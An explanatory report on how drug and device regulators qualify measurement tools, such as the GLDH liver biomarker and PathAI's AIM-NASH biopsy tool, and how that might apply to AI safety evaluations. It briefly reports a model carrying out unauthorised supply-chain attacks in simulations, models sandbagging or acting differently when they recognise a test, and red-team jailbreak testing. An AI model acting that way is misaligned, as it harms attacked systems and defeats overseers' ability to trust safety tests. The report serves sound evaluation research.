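# Qualifying AI safety evaluations: regulators, consortia and evidence from real-world outcomes

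## What it means to qualify a safety test

An AI safety evaluation measures an AI model's dangerous capabilities, its behaviour or the strength of its safeguards. A company may use the score to decide whether to release the model, and a regulator may use it to decide whether to step in. Both need to know whether the score is good enough evidence for that decision. Regulators of drugs and medical devices have the same problem with blood tests, scans and symptom questionnaires, and they have a formal procedure for it called qualification. Once a regulator qualifies a measurement tool, anyone may rely on it for one stated use without a new review each time. No comparable procedure appears to exist yet for tests of AI models.

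A case from 2026 shows why qualifying a safety test might be useful. In August the AI developer OpenAI announced that, based on preliminary results, it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. This level is part of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out what the company tests for and which safeguards the results call for. OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Before reaching a final rating, the company paused activities with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and planned to have government agencies and independent organisations test the model before deployment, according to Help Net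 Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra was released in September as the first model rated Critical. OpenAI limited the released version to defensive work and opened the advanced functions in stages, as ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026) reported.

Ruling out a capability is harder than showing that it exists. A model that breaks into a realistic network has demonstrated the ability, but one that fails may lack the ability or may not have been tested with the prompts, tools and training needed to bring it out, a process called elicitation. The same test can therefore be strong evidence for tightening security around a model and weak evidence for relaxing it. Nobody can judge whether the test is good without knowing which decision it will inform.

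### Capabilities, behaviour and safeguards

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do. For example, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to work through a chain of attack steps on its own. The ranges have lacked the active defenders and defensive tools of a well-protected real network. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains that if a model is very capable at hacking or biology, its developer may make it decline certain tasks for the general public.

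Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluator's account of its own hacking tests, shows the gap between a score and such a decision. On the "Hard" tier of a suite that uses real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 17% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved a challenge in the "Elite" tier. Astra is plainly stronger on these tasks, but even a more precise measurement of its success rate would not settle whether 39% amounts to OpenAI's Critical level.

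Behaviour evaluations test what a model tends to do, rather than what it is able to do. In simulations that AISI reported on in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra engaged in unauthorised supply-chain attacks (attacks on software that other systems depend on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A developer that sees such results may disclose the behaviour or delay a release.

Safeguard evaluations measure how well the protections around a model withstand attempts to bypass them. Typically a "red team" of testers tries jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to subvert the model's restrictions, for example to get weapons instructions from a model trained to refuse them. The result helps determine whether a model with dangerous abilities can be released, and to whom. OpenAI scaled up this kind of testing for Astra once it could not rule out the Critical level. A red team's failure to find flaws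 does not show that the risk is low, because testers with little time or limited access often miss them. NPR also counts assessments of a company's safety protocols as evaluations, a broader category than tests of the safeguards themselves.

Developers tie test results to action through what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls if-then commitments. For instance, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help novices make a biological weapon, the developer adds stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring. Because a capability score triggers these safeguards, an error in the score can lead the developer to apply the wrong ones.

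### A blood test for liver injury

Medicine has a vocabulary for these problems, and one blood test can illustrate most of it. In a trial of a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease in which muscle degenerates, doctors must watch for liver injury caused by the drug. They usually measure alanine aminotransferase (ALT), an enzyme that damaged liver cells release into the blood. Damaged muscle releases ALT too, so these patients may have high readings even when their livers are healthy. Glutamate dehydrogenase (GLDH) is an enzyme found mainly in the liver, and muscle injury does not affect its level. In November 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) qualified GLDH as an additional sign of liver injury for trials like this one. The evidence came from a consortium, a group of organisations that pool data and money to build a case none would build alone.

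GLDH is a biomarker, a measured characteristic of the body that indicates a biological process or a response to treatment. The official US glossary, the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), distinguishes biomarkers from measures of how a person feels, functions or survives. A direct measure of any of these is a clinical endpoint, and death is the clearest example. A patient cannot feel a raised enzyme level but may well feel the liver failure that follows.

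Some biomarkers serve as surrogate endpoints, which trials use in place of a clinical endpoint because researchers expect them to predict it. In the standard example, a company can win approval for a blood-pressure drug by showing that it lowers blood pressure, without a new trial that counts strokes, because a large body of earlier evidence links lower blood pressure to fewer strokes. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group reserves the term "validated surrogate endpoint" for measures with this degree of support, which usually means a clear mechanism and data from several randomised trials. GLDH, a safety biomarker, has a more limited use. Doctors read it together with ALT and the other standard markers to help judge whether toxicity is present.

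An AI test score seems more like a biomarker than a clinical endpoint, because a model's success on a simulated network does not itself harm anyone. But a company that releases a model solely because it scored low is using the score much as a drug trial uses a surrogate endpoint, so it needs more evidence that the score predicts real-world harm.

### Validating, qualifying, recognising and approving

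A claim that a product has passed a test, or that the test has official backing, can refer to any of four different acts. The table compares them, using the liver test as the medical example and a cyber range as the AI example. The AI entries describe what each act would involve, whether or not anyone performs it today.

| Act | What it settles | The liver test | A cyber range |
|---|---|---|---|
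| Validating a test | Whether evidence supports the proposed reading and use of the results | Researchers show that an assay measures GLDH accurately and that GLDH reveals liver damage | Researchers show that scores are repeatable and track real attacking ability |
| Qualifying a test for a use | Whether anyone may rely on it for that use | The FDA accepts GLDH for trial participants with muscle damage | A regulator accepts the range for one decision, such as which models need the tightest security |
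| Recognising an evaluator | Whether an organisation is competent to run tests | A government agency certifies the laboratory | A government designates a testing organisation |
| Approving a product | Whether people may sell or use it | The FDA approves or refuses the muscular dystrophy drug | A company or regulator allows the model's release |

Certifying a laboratory is different from validating a test, though the two are easily confused. In the United States, laboratories that test human blood to assess health generally need a certificate under a programme called CLIA. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs the programme and describes its purpose as accurate, reliable and timely testing. CMS's *Laboratory Developed Tests (LDTs) Frequently Asked Questions* (2013) states that the programme does not address whether any test is clinically valid. So even if a certified laboratory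 measures GLDH without error, its certificate is not evidence that GLDH reveals liver injury. The distinction matters for AI because the laws passed or proposed so far appear to recognise evaluators more than tests.

*About Biomarkers and Qualification* explains that FDA qualifies the biomarker, not the method of measuring it. Another company may measure GLDH with a different assay, provided that the assay is analytically validated and performs much as the original did. Qualification also does not clear any assay for use in patient care or qualify the biomarker for clinical practice, according to FDA slides on the programme. For AI, it is less clear what a regulator would be qualifying. GLDH is one substance, so two good assays should agree about how much of it a sample contains. "Ability to carry out cyberattacks" has no comparable unit of measurement, and two test suites may measure rather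 different things under that name. A regulator would probably have to tie its finding to a particular test, and perhaps to a particular version of it.

Regulators can also approve a product without qualifying the tools used to evaluate it. FDA's *Qualifying a Biomarker through the Biomarker Qualification Program* allows a company to use an unqualified biomarker, and FDA reviewers may accept it for that one drug. A biomarker does not become qualified even if it has supported claims on a drug's label. Qualification lets other companies use the biomarker for the same purpose in their own programmes. By the same logic, OpenAI's decisions about Astra may have been sound, but they did not qualify its cyber tests for use on anyone else's model.

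### The Institute of Medicine's three steps

In 2010, at the FDA's request, a committee of the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, proposed a general three-step scheme for judging biomarkers (*Evaluation of Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints in Chronic Disease*).

1. **Analytical validation** asks how well the test measures the thing it is supposed to measure. For GLDH that includes the smallest amount an assay can detect, the imprecision of readings near the cutoff between normal and abnormal, and whether different laboratories get the same result from the same sample.
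2. **Qualification**, in the committee's sense, assesses the evidence that connects the biomarker to the disease. Reviewers look at whether the two go together, and at whether treatments that change the biomarker also change the clinical outcome.
3. **Utilisation** asks whether all this evidence is enough for the particular use that someone proposes.

The committee uses "qualification" to mean a review of evidence. The FDA uses it to mean the formal conclusion that a tool is reliable within a stated context of use. The context of use is a written statement of what the tool measures, in what setting and for which decision. The committee put the question of how a tool will be used under "utilisation". The FDA-NIH glossary follows the FDA's meaning, which is the one that matters for any regulator considering qualifying AI safety tests.

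GLDH is an example of how the last step narrows a claim. The FDA's decision letter, *Drug Development Tool Qualification Determination* (2025), limits the biomarker to trial participants whose liver enzymes are high because of muscle injury or degeneration, when doctors are considering drug-induced liver injury. The FDA also noted that nobody had studied GLDH in patients with existing liver disease, a gap that a good assay and a real link to liver damage do not fill.

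The committee separated the steps because poorly validated tests had often undermined the later work of linking a biomarker to disease, and because earlier schemes had tended to mix the evidence with the proposed use. It rejected a checklist as unworkable because each use carries different risks and calls for scientific judgement. The National Academies chapter *The Biomarker Evaluation Process* explains that the committee knew of no evaluation that would hold for any purpose and did not expect to see one, although some people had hoped for this.

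The amount of evidence needed depends on the use, from relatively little for an exploratory use to a great deal for a surrogate endpoint. A surrogate must be associated with the disease, but that isn't enough, because a treatment can improve the biomarker without helping the patient. The Institute of Medicine committee also warned that a finding may not carry over to a related use, or even to an essentially identical use at a later date, and it wanted expert panels to keep reviewing their conclusions as data came in. That warning seems to apply even more to AI, where the models under test change within months.

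### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues call the central difficulty with AI tests the "evaluation gap". A model's scores before release are not a dependable guide to how useful or dangerous it will be once people use it. They give three reasons. Many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) do not measure the ability they claim to, for example because a model can pick the right multiple-choice answer by a shortcut. Benchmark results also do not reliably predict what happens when varied users interact with a model in real settings. And testers cannot anticipate every way a model might fail after release, because its possible uses are so diverse.

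Most of this trouble falls outside the Institute of Medicine's analytical validation step. A score that a model earns by shortcuts can pass a repeatability check but fail a check of whether it measures the intended ability. The weak connection to real use is a problem for the qualification step, and unforeseen uses are a problem for utilisation. Repeatability is not guaranteed either. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher on AI evaluation, told NPR that moving from a single model to a system, and then to several agents working together, adds new sources of variation to the result.

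Test scores can be too high or too low, so no simple correction will work. Tests often seem to overstate how useful a model will be in practice, since they leave out much of the complexity of real tasks. They can also miss dangerous abilities, because models sometimes underperform in evaluations or behave differently when they recognise a test. A company that discounted every score by a fixed amount would be more likely to miss those abilities.

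Bengio and colleagues point out that companies and governments already base highly consequential release decisions partly on these evaluations, and that there is no established way to validate, before release, a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable. Still, Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group of evaluators, told NPR that the evaluations are among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, said it was very difficult to learn much from them beyond the settings tested, but he saw fairly strong evidence that when current models game their tasks, they are not doing so in pursuit of some very long-term goal.

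## How drug and device regulators qualify a measurement tool

For decades the FDA judged biomarkers only as part of reviews of particular drugs. A company that wanted to rely on a biomarker put the supporting data in its application, and the biomarker gained wider acceptance slowly, as studies accumulated. The agency set up a voluntary qualification programme in 2007. In December 2016 Congress gave the programme a legal basis through the 21st Century Cures Act, which added section 507 to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

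Under Section 507, the FDA qualifies "drug development tools". These include biomarkers, clinical outcome assessments such as symptom questionnaires, and animal models for testing drugs against threats like anthrax, for which efficacy trials in people would be unethical. Drug companies, universities and consortia can all apply.

### Letter of intent, plan and full package

An applicant makes three submissions, and the FDA must accept each one before the applicant can make the next. The target times in the table come from the FDA's final guidance on the procedure, *Qualification Process for Drug Development Tools* (2020).

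| Submission | What the applicant sends | What the FDA decides | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of intent | A short description of the tool, the need for it, the proposed context of use and the scientific rationale | Whether to admit the project | 3 months |
| Qualification plan | Existing data, gaps in knowledge, protocols and analysis plans for new studies, and a timetable | Whether the applicant may go on to the final stage | 6 months |
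| Full qualification package | Complete studies, results and analysis code, usually with data on each participant | Whether to qualify the tool for the stated use | 10 months |

Every submission goes through the same review. FDA staff first check that it is complete and understandable, and the agency sets no time limit for this check because submissions vary so much. The review clock starts only after the submission passes and the FDA sends the applicant a memorandum. Specialists in the tool and its proposed use, who may include outside experts, then examine the science and make a recommendation. A committee of scientists and senior medical officers from the FDA's drug and biologics centres decides.

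The committee uses the letter of intent to judge whether a project is worth pursuing. It may turn a project down because the science is weak, the tool meets no real need, the applicant lacks the data or resources to finish, or the tool would be impractical in a trial. The applicant can then revise and resubmit the letter. The FDA warns that extra measurements or additional contexts of use detract from a submission, even when the findings are positive. Acceptance at this stage does not mean that the tool works. In one acceptance letter, the FDA agreed that a biomarker for finding suitable patients for liver disease trials might meet an existing need, but asked for details of the measurement method, the existing data and the gaps in knowledge.

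The applicant responds to requests like these in the qualification plan, which summarises the evidence so far, identifies what is missing and includes protocols for the studies that will fill the gaps. The FDA's reply lists the data it expects in the final package, so an applicant can learn about a flawed design before paying for the study. If a project makes no progress at this stage for a long time, or the applicant stops answering requests for an update, the FDA treats it as withdrawn, though the applicant may start again with a new letter.

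At the last stage, the FDA may qualify the tool for the proposed use, qualify it for a different use, or refuse it. After a refusal, the applicant can resubmit the package or start over. The FDA publishes its decision letters, its reviews of full packages and the main information from all three submissions, so later applicants can see what evidence was enough.

The three targets add up to 19 months of FDA review, not counting the initial checks or the time applicants need to gather data. The guidance sets a target of six months for a plan, counted from the memorandum. AgencyIQ's *At Friends of Cancer Research meeting, excitement over novel cancer biomarkers*, an article from a regulatory news service, instead counts the six months from the day the applicant submits the plan. Friends of Cancer Research's *The Biomarker Qualification Program*, a post by a US advocacy group, gives the target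 as six months in one place and seven in another.

A regulator working at this speed could not qualify a test in time to respond to a worrying result from a new AI model. OpenAI released Astra the month after it first warned about the model. The regulator would have to qualify the test in advance, probably before the models it was meant for existed.

### How the evidence required depends on the use

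Under FDA's 2018 draft guidance *Biomarker Qualification*, the amount of evidence an applicant must provide depends on the need for the biomarker, its context of use, and the benefits and risks of relying on it. The need is whatever existing tools cannot do. For example, the enzyme GLDH is needed to tell liver damage from muscle damage. Each project may propose only one context of use, which states the biomarker's category (such as diagnostic or safety) and purpose, along with details such as the stage of drug development and the patients or animals involved.

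To assess the risks, the applicant must work out what would happen if the biomarker were wrong. A safety biomarker that misses early toxicity exposes trial participants to serious reactions. One that falsely signals toxicity may lead a company to abandon a good drug. The applicant can reduce these risks by proposing that doctors read the new marker together with existing ones, which is how they use GLDH. If the benefits far outweigh the risks, or the applicant can limit the risks, the FDA may accept more uncertainty in the evidence.

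The evidence combines analytical validation with clinical validation. Clinical validation shows that the biomarker's relationship with the outcome is good enough for the proposed use. The two depend on each other because researchers need a reliable test before they can choose a cutoff between normal and abnormal, and they need the cutoff to finish validating the test.

The strongest evidence that a biomarker is linked to the outcome comes from studies designed to test that link. Applicants often reuse data from trials with other aims, and a few may rely entirely on published literature. The FDA wants them to write the analysis plan before they look at the biomarker results, and to allow for the chance that one of many candidate biomarkers will look good by luck. A second, independent dataset makes the finding more credible.

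For a yes-or-no outcome, applicants can report sensitivity, the share of true cases that the biomarker detects, and specificity, the share of non-cases that it correctly identifies as negative. Moving the cutoff usually raises one and lowers the other, so the best cutoff depends on whether missed cases or false positives would do more harm in the proposed use. The FDA sets no minimum figure for the strength of the relationship between biomarker and outcome.

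Sometimes the outcome itself is hard to measure. Researchers commonly judge new markers of kidney injury against serum creatinine, a blood marker that is not a very sensitive or specific sign of such injury. In such cases, the FDA considers all the available evidence together. Anyone validating a cyber range would have a similar problem, because no settled measure of real attacking ability exists to compare it with.

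The standard of evidence for a single biomarker can vary widely, and tumour DNA in the blood is a good example. Cancer cells shed fragments of DNA, and the amount in the blood gives some indication of how much tumour a patient has. At a February 2026 meeting that AgencyIQ covered, an executive at the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb said that many companies already use these measurements to select doses or help decide whether to continue with a drug. The measurement is only one consideration in those decisions, and a company that picks a poor dose may still discover the mistake in a later trial.

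Using the same measurement as the main endpoint in a trial meant to win approval would be much riskier. Patients could be given a drug because it lowered their tumour DNA, before anyone knew whether it helped them live longer. An FDA oncologist told the meeting that the agency was not ready to accept tumour DNA as such an endpoint. A project pooling trial data had found that patients whose tumour DNA fell tended to survive longer, but that a drug's effect on tumour DNA predicted its effect on survival less well.

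The FDA's draft guidance recommends qualifying a biomarker for an easier use first. An applicant could seek qualification for selecting doses, let companies gain experience with the biomarker, and return with the extra data to seek qualification as a trial endpoint. Similarly, an AI regulator could first qualify a cyber range for deciding which models need closer study, long before anyone relies on it to decide which models are safe to release.

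### Device tools, ISTAND and the European route

The FDA's device centre runs its own programme outside section 507. FDA's *Qualification of Medical Device Development Tools* (2023) divides it into two phases. In the proposal phase, the applicant describes the tool, its context of use and the plan for testing it, and sets acceptance criteria, meaning the results that will count as success. The centre aims to reply in about 90 days. In the qualification phase, which has no target time, the applicant submits the evidence and the centre compares it with those criteria. The centre qualifies the tool if the evidence supports the use and the probable advantages of relying on the tool outweigh its limitations. If the tool falls short, the centre may refuse it or recommend a change to the context of use.

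The FDA's device programme may be a closer model for AI tests than its drug programme. The drug programme qualified the biomarker GLDH but no particular assay for it, whereas the device centre can qualify a specific test or instrument. The device centre also qualifies artificial test settings, such as computational models and "phantoms", objects that stand in for human tissue when engineers evaluate a scanner. A cyber range similarly stands in for a real network.

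The device programme also protects proprietary material more. The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence for each qualified tool, but first asks the tool's developer for permission, to avoid disclosing anything proprietary. The developer may also charge for licences. This protection would suit AI tests, which lose much of their value if model developers can train on the questions. But it would also make it harder for outsiders to check the regulator's reasoning.

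A newer programme called ISTAND takes drug development tools that do not fit the established categories. Applicants make the usual three submissions, but according to the FDA's *Innovative Science and Technology Approaches for New Drugs (ISTAND) Program Submission Process*, staff first screen each letter of intent for its quality, the need for the tool, its feasibility and whether the FDA has experts free to review it. If qualification turns out to be the wrong route for a very new kind of tool, ISTAND staff help the applicant find another, such as a public meeting or new FDA guidance on the subject.

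In Europe, an applicant can ask the European Medicines Agency (EMA) for qualification advice on its plan to validate a method. After carrying out the studies, it can return for a qualification opinion on the results. The EMA consults the public on a draft before adopting the opinion. PathAI, a company in Boston, took an AI tool for reading liver biopsies through both steps. It received advice in 2021 and submitted its results in June 2023. The EMA consulted the public from December 2024 to January 2025 and adopted a favourable opinion in February.

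### An AI tool that reads liver biopsies

The tool is called AIM-NASH, or AIM-MASH since doctors renamed the disease. MASH is a severe form of fatty liver disease that can lead to cirrhosis, liver cancer or death. Drug trials usually track it with biopsies. A pathologist grades each sample for fat (0 to 3), inflammation (0 to 3) and ballooning, a swelling of liver cells (0 to 2), and separately stages the scarring from 0 to 4. Pathologists often disagree with each other about these grades and sometimes with their own earlier readings. PathAI's *Biomarker Qualification Letter of Intent (LOI)* (2020) put the variation within a single reader at 15 to 50%, about the size of the effect researchers expected from the drugs.

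AIM-NASH first uses a neural network to mark features such as fat and scar tissue in a digital image of the biopsy. Other networks, trained on scores given by ten expert liver pathologists, then turn the pattern of those features into the standard grades.

The European Medicines Agency's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) sets out a context of use with these terms:

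- **What it measures:** disease activity in MASH trial biopsies, from the grades for fat, ballooning and inflammation and the stage of scarring.
- **Who uses it:** a single central pathologist, with the tool as an aid.
- **For which decisions:** enrolling patients in phase 2 and phase 3 trials, and evaluating primary or secondary outcomes where the trial bases these on biopsies.
- **What the pathologist must do:** confirm that the sample is good enough to evaluate, look for any additional findings, then review the output and accept or reject each grade and the stage of scarring.
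- **Equipment:** slides scanned on one named model, the Aperio AT2.

The FDA qualified the tool in December 2025, its first qualification of an AI drug development tool. Pathologists look at the whole slide image as well as the tool's scores and remain fully responsible for the final interpretation (FDA, 2025).

PathAI began with a more ambitious claim, proposing the tool to the FDA in a 2020 letter as a surrogate endpoint for measuring whether patients responded to treatment. Its first proposal to the EMA described a monitoring biomarker that would assist pathologists, and the final European wording makes the pathologist's active role part of the context of use. The claim became narrower and more exact over those five years, as often happens when an applicant negotiates with a regulator.

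To validate AIM-NASH, PathAI compared it with the method trials already use, in which two expert readers score each biopsy and a third settles disagreements. The company used weighted kappa to measure how closely AIM-NASH and individual pathologists each agreed with this panel. Weighted kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In the version PathAI used, a disagreement of two grades counts twice as much as a disagreement of one.

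The final study tested the tool under its intended conditions. The tool was no worse than individual pathologists at assessing fat and scarring, within a margin fixed in advance, and it was better at assessing inflammation and ballooning, the two features on which pathologists disagree most. The FDA was more cautious in its summary, stating only that pathologists using the tool matched the expert consensus about as well as pathologists working alone.

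PathAI (2025) reported in a press release that the validation included more than 1,400 trial biopsies and that the algorithm was 100% repeatable. The comparison with the expert panel is stronger evidence than the repeatability, because software that always gives the same answer also repeats its mistakes.

Trials already relied on biopsies, so PathAI only had to show that its tool helped pathologists read them well. It did not have to show that biopsy scores predict liver failure or death. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (Dean, Neufeld and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes AI models that automate the reading of an existing endpoint from models that predict a future outcome. The first kind works from the same features that define the endpoint. A model that predicts future heart failure from a heart tracing is a reliable substitute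 for the outcome only if the treatment's effect on heart failure also appears in the tracing, and researchers cannot test that assumption with data that lack the outcomes.

AIM-NASH is a limited precedent for AI safety because regulators qualified it as an instrument for measuring liver tissue, whereas a safety test measures the AI system itself. The nearest equivalent in AI safety is probably an automated grader, a model that scores another model's answers. Its developer could compare it with a panel of human graders, much as PathAI compared AIM-NASH with pathologists.

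The European opinion covers only the current, "locked" version of AIM-NASH, and PathAI might have to qualify the tool again after a major change, such as adding a substantial amount of training data. The European Medicines Agency has no simpler procedure for updating a qualification. The same condition would apply directly to AI safety evaluations, and developers would run into the problem sooner than PathAI has because they often revise their automated graders and test suites.

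### The programme's record

The FDA qualified 11 biomarkers between the start of its programme in 2007 and early 2026, according to AgencyIQ. It qualified three of these, GLDH, AIM-NASH and hip bone density, in November and December 2025, after qualifying none since 2018. FDA (2025) accepted hip bone density as a surrogate endpoint for osteoporosis drugs.

Collins, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Hurry Up and Wait*, counted only eight qualified biomarkers, because their data stop on 1 July 2025. They found 99 biomarker projects in the FDA's database, 61 of which the agency had accepted. About half of the accepted projects had got no further than the letter of intent. All eight qualified biomarkers had gone through the process that the FDA used before section 507, so at that date the three-stage procedure had not yet produced any. Many of the other accepted projects were still under way,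 so eight out of 61 is not a success rate.

These totals leave out symptom questionnaires, animal models, ISTAND projects and device tools. They count qualification projects, each of which may cover several substances. For example, one entry in FDA's *List of Qualified Biomarkers* covers seven urinary markers of kidney injury in rats.

Collins and colleagues also measured how long each step took:

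| Step | Projects with dates | Median time | FDA target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the letter of intent | 43 | 6 months | 3 months |
| Applicant's work on the plan | 16 | 32 months | None |
| Review of the plan | 13 | 14 months | 6 months |

Reviews of letters have taken longer since the FDA published its targets in November 2020. The median was 13.4 months for the 12 letters submitted after that date, compared with 5.1 months for earlier ones. Reviews of plans have sped up somewhat, to a median of 11.9 months. Collins and colleagues describe the overall figure for plans as seven months over target, but it is eight months over the six-month target in the guidance. They also count from the day of submission, while the FDA starts counting later, so the true overrun is smaller than either figure by an unknown amount.

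PathAI's experience was fairly typical of the early stages. Its records show a first meeting with the FDA in January 2020, a letter of intent that April and a decision on the letter in September. The qualification came more than five years after the letter. Michael Montalto, PathAI's former chief scientific officer, told the 2026 meeting that the programme's lack of dedicated resources had led to long gaps between stages and that the company had struggled to find out what validation the FDA would accept. The FDA has acknowledged delays when staff shortages leave it without the right experts.

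Many companies avoid the programme by negotiating the use of a biomarker within their own drug applications. Collins and colleagues call this the most common way to develop a new biomarker, though they do not count the companies that do it. According to Friends of Cancer Research's *Modernizing the FDA Biomarker Qualification Program* (2026), companies choose this route because they can develop the biomarker on the same schedule as the drug, keep their data private and avoid paying for evidence that competitors can use for free. However, the next company that wants to use the biomarker may have to justify it again.

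Small technology firms often have no drug of their own to attach a biomarker to. They also have the most to lose from publishing details of a tool, because they sell the tool itself. A former congressional staff member who helped draft the 2016 law recalled that companies became less enthusiastic once lawmakers dropped a confidential route from the bill.

A biomarker can also gain acceptance in a third way, through scientific consensus that develops outside any single application. For example, the FDA worked with a university and an international consortium to assess whether the amount of cancer remaining after treatment for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, could support early approvals. It presented the evidence to a public advisory committee in 2024 and later drafted guidance. This work helps every company working on the disease, but it took a great deal of time and data, and nobody can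 predict at the outset when a consensus will be strong enough.

Even a successful applicant may not get the full benefit of qualification. The FDA says in *Drug Development Tool (DDT) Qualification Programs* that companies can generally avoid a fresh review of a qualified tool. Yet in the Friends of Cancer Research paper, the working group reported that companies were unsure whether the FDA's drug reviewers would accept a qualified biomarker without further justification, especially near the limits of its context of use. The group included several drug companies and PathAI, which all have an interest in a faster and more dependable programme, but their complaint concerns the main benefit of qualification. A company gains little by qualifying a biomarker if reviewers ask for the evidence again with each new drug.

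## Stating what an AI safety test may be used for

A regulator qualifies a biomarker or a device tool for one context of use, which states what the tool may be used for. An AI safety test would need such a statement too. The applicant proposes it before most of the evidence exists, so that reviewers can judge the evidence against it. AI test reports tend to put the same kind of detail in a list of caveats after the result, where people who cite the score can easily leave it out.

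### Validity belongs to a claim

The argument for first stating what a test will be used for comes from educational and psychological testing. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI. The paper argues that a test is neither valid nor invalid in itself, because the same score can support one claim well and another badly. Several professional bodies endorse this view, but some measurement theorists disagree.

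One example is a model that accurately solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Concluding that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook is a modest step, because Olympiad problems often draw on related techniques. The score gives much less support to the claim that the model reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert, since human reasoning also involves things like common sense and adaptability.

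Accuracy on the textbook questions is a "criterion", something that testers can measure directly. Mathematical reasoning is a "construct", an abstract quality that they can only infer. Salaudeen and colleagues ask three questions about any claim:

- Is it about a criterion or a construct?
- Is it about the property that the test measured, or a different one?
- Does the measurement support it directly, or only through a construct in between?

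A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured. "The model took control of this simulated network in every run" is a claim about a criterion. "The model could take control of a well-protected company's network" requires two further inferences, from the runs to a general ability to carry out attacks and from that ability to real networks.

Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish five kinds of validity. For a cyber range, they would lead to questions like these:

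| Kind of validity | Question about a cyber range |
|---|---|
| Content | Does the range cover the relevant kinds of network and attack? |
| Criterion | Do scores agree with an established measure, or predict later outcomes? |
| Construct | Do scores reflect attacking ability, and only that? |
| External | Would the result hold on a different network? |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the scores? |

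How much each of the five matters depends on the claim. For example, a forecast about real companies relies on external validity, while a claim about performance on the range itself needs little of it.

This approach also gives testers a reason to keep an imperfect test. Olympiad scores, for example, may be a poor measure of general reasoning but still support a narrower claim. A mismatch between a score and the claim it is used to support can have serious consequences when the law relies on that score. Salaudeen and colleagues note that Article 51 of the EU AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. If the benchmarks do not capture that risk, the classification may create a false sense of security.

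### The FDA's seven steps for AI models

FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) turns similar ideas into a procedure. It covers AI models that produce evidence about a drug, for example by predicting which patients will have a bad reaction. In a safety test, the AI model is under study and the test produces the evidence, so a regulator borrowing this framework would apply the framework's questions to the test rather than to the model.

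The FDA issued the framework as a draft for comment in January 2025, and it is unclear whether a final version has followed. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported that turnover among senior officials had made the pace of the agency's AI strategy uncertain. The draft has seven steps:

1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, including what the model does, how people will use its output and what other evidence they will consider.
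3. Assess the risk of relying on the model.
4. Plan how to show that its output is credible for this use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the use.

The risk in step 3 combines two ratings. "Model influence" is how much the model's output counts relative to other evidence, and "decision consequence" is how much harm a wrong decision could do. The FDA places the ratings on a grid instead of multiplying them, and the risk rises with either one.

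In the first of two hypothetical examples, Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so everyone in earlier trials stayed in hospital for 24 hours after each dose. The company now wants to use an AI model to identify low-risk participants who can go home. The model's influence is high because it alone would decide, and the consequence of a mistake is high because someone could be left without treatment during a severe reaction. The overall risk is therefore high.

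An AI system checks images of vials of Drug B, an injectable medicine, to see whether each contains the right volume. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials from every batch. This separate check makes the AI system's influence low and brings the overall risk down to medium.

The same reasoning applies to a safety test. A cyber score has little influence when a developer uses it as one of several reasons to examine a model more closely, and a mistake leads to some extra work. The score has a great deal of influence when a developer releases a model without restrictions because the score is low, and that decision could cause serious harm.

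The FDA expects stricter acceptance criteria and a more detailed plan for riskier uses. Test data must be independent of the data used to develop the model, and performance figures need confidence intervals. If a person will work with the model, the plan should evaluate the two together. Many AI safety tests run the model alone, even though the concern may be a human attacker using the model.

If the evidence falls short at step 7, the company can bring in other evidence to reduce the model's influence, test more rigorously, use more development data, add controls to limit the risk or change its modelling approach. Otherwise the context of use has to be rejected or revised, possibly over several rounds.

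### Widening the use in stages

Repeated revision fits with the FDA's advice to start a biomarker on an easier use, because each use can produce evidence for the next. If a regulator first recognised a cyber range only for choosing which models need closer study, those studies would show how often the range had identified the right models. The range's developer could then use that record to apply for a more demanding use, which the regulator would decide on separately as a new context of use.

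In an August discussion paper, the FDA (2026) described a related sequence it is considering for medical devices that use generative AI. A company would first benchmark the device outside the clinic, then confirm its performance in clinical use. According to the law firm Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), the agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards.

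These are ideas for public comment, and clear cases of a regulator widening a tool's use in stages are hard to find. PathAI instead narrowed its proposed use of AIM-NASH from a surrogate endpoint to an aid for pathologists. Staging also carries the risk that once a test is officially accepted for a small purpose, people may cite it for larger ones, so the first statement of its use has to name the uses it excludes.

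### Seven elements of a context of use

No regulator appears to have set a format for AI safety tests. A workable statement would need at least these elements:

| Element | What to state | Likely mistake if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Property claimed | The ability, behaviour or protection, described by what the model must do | Treating success on one kind of task as a general ability |
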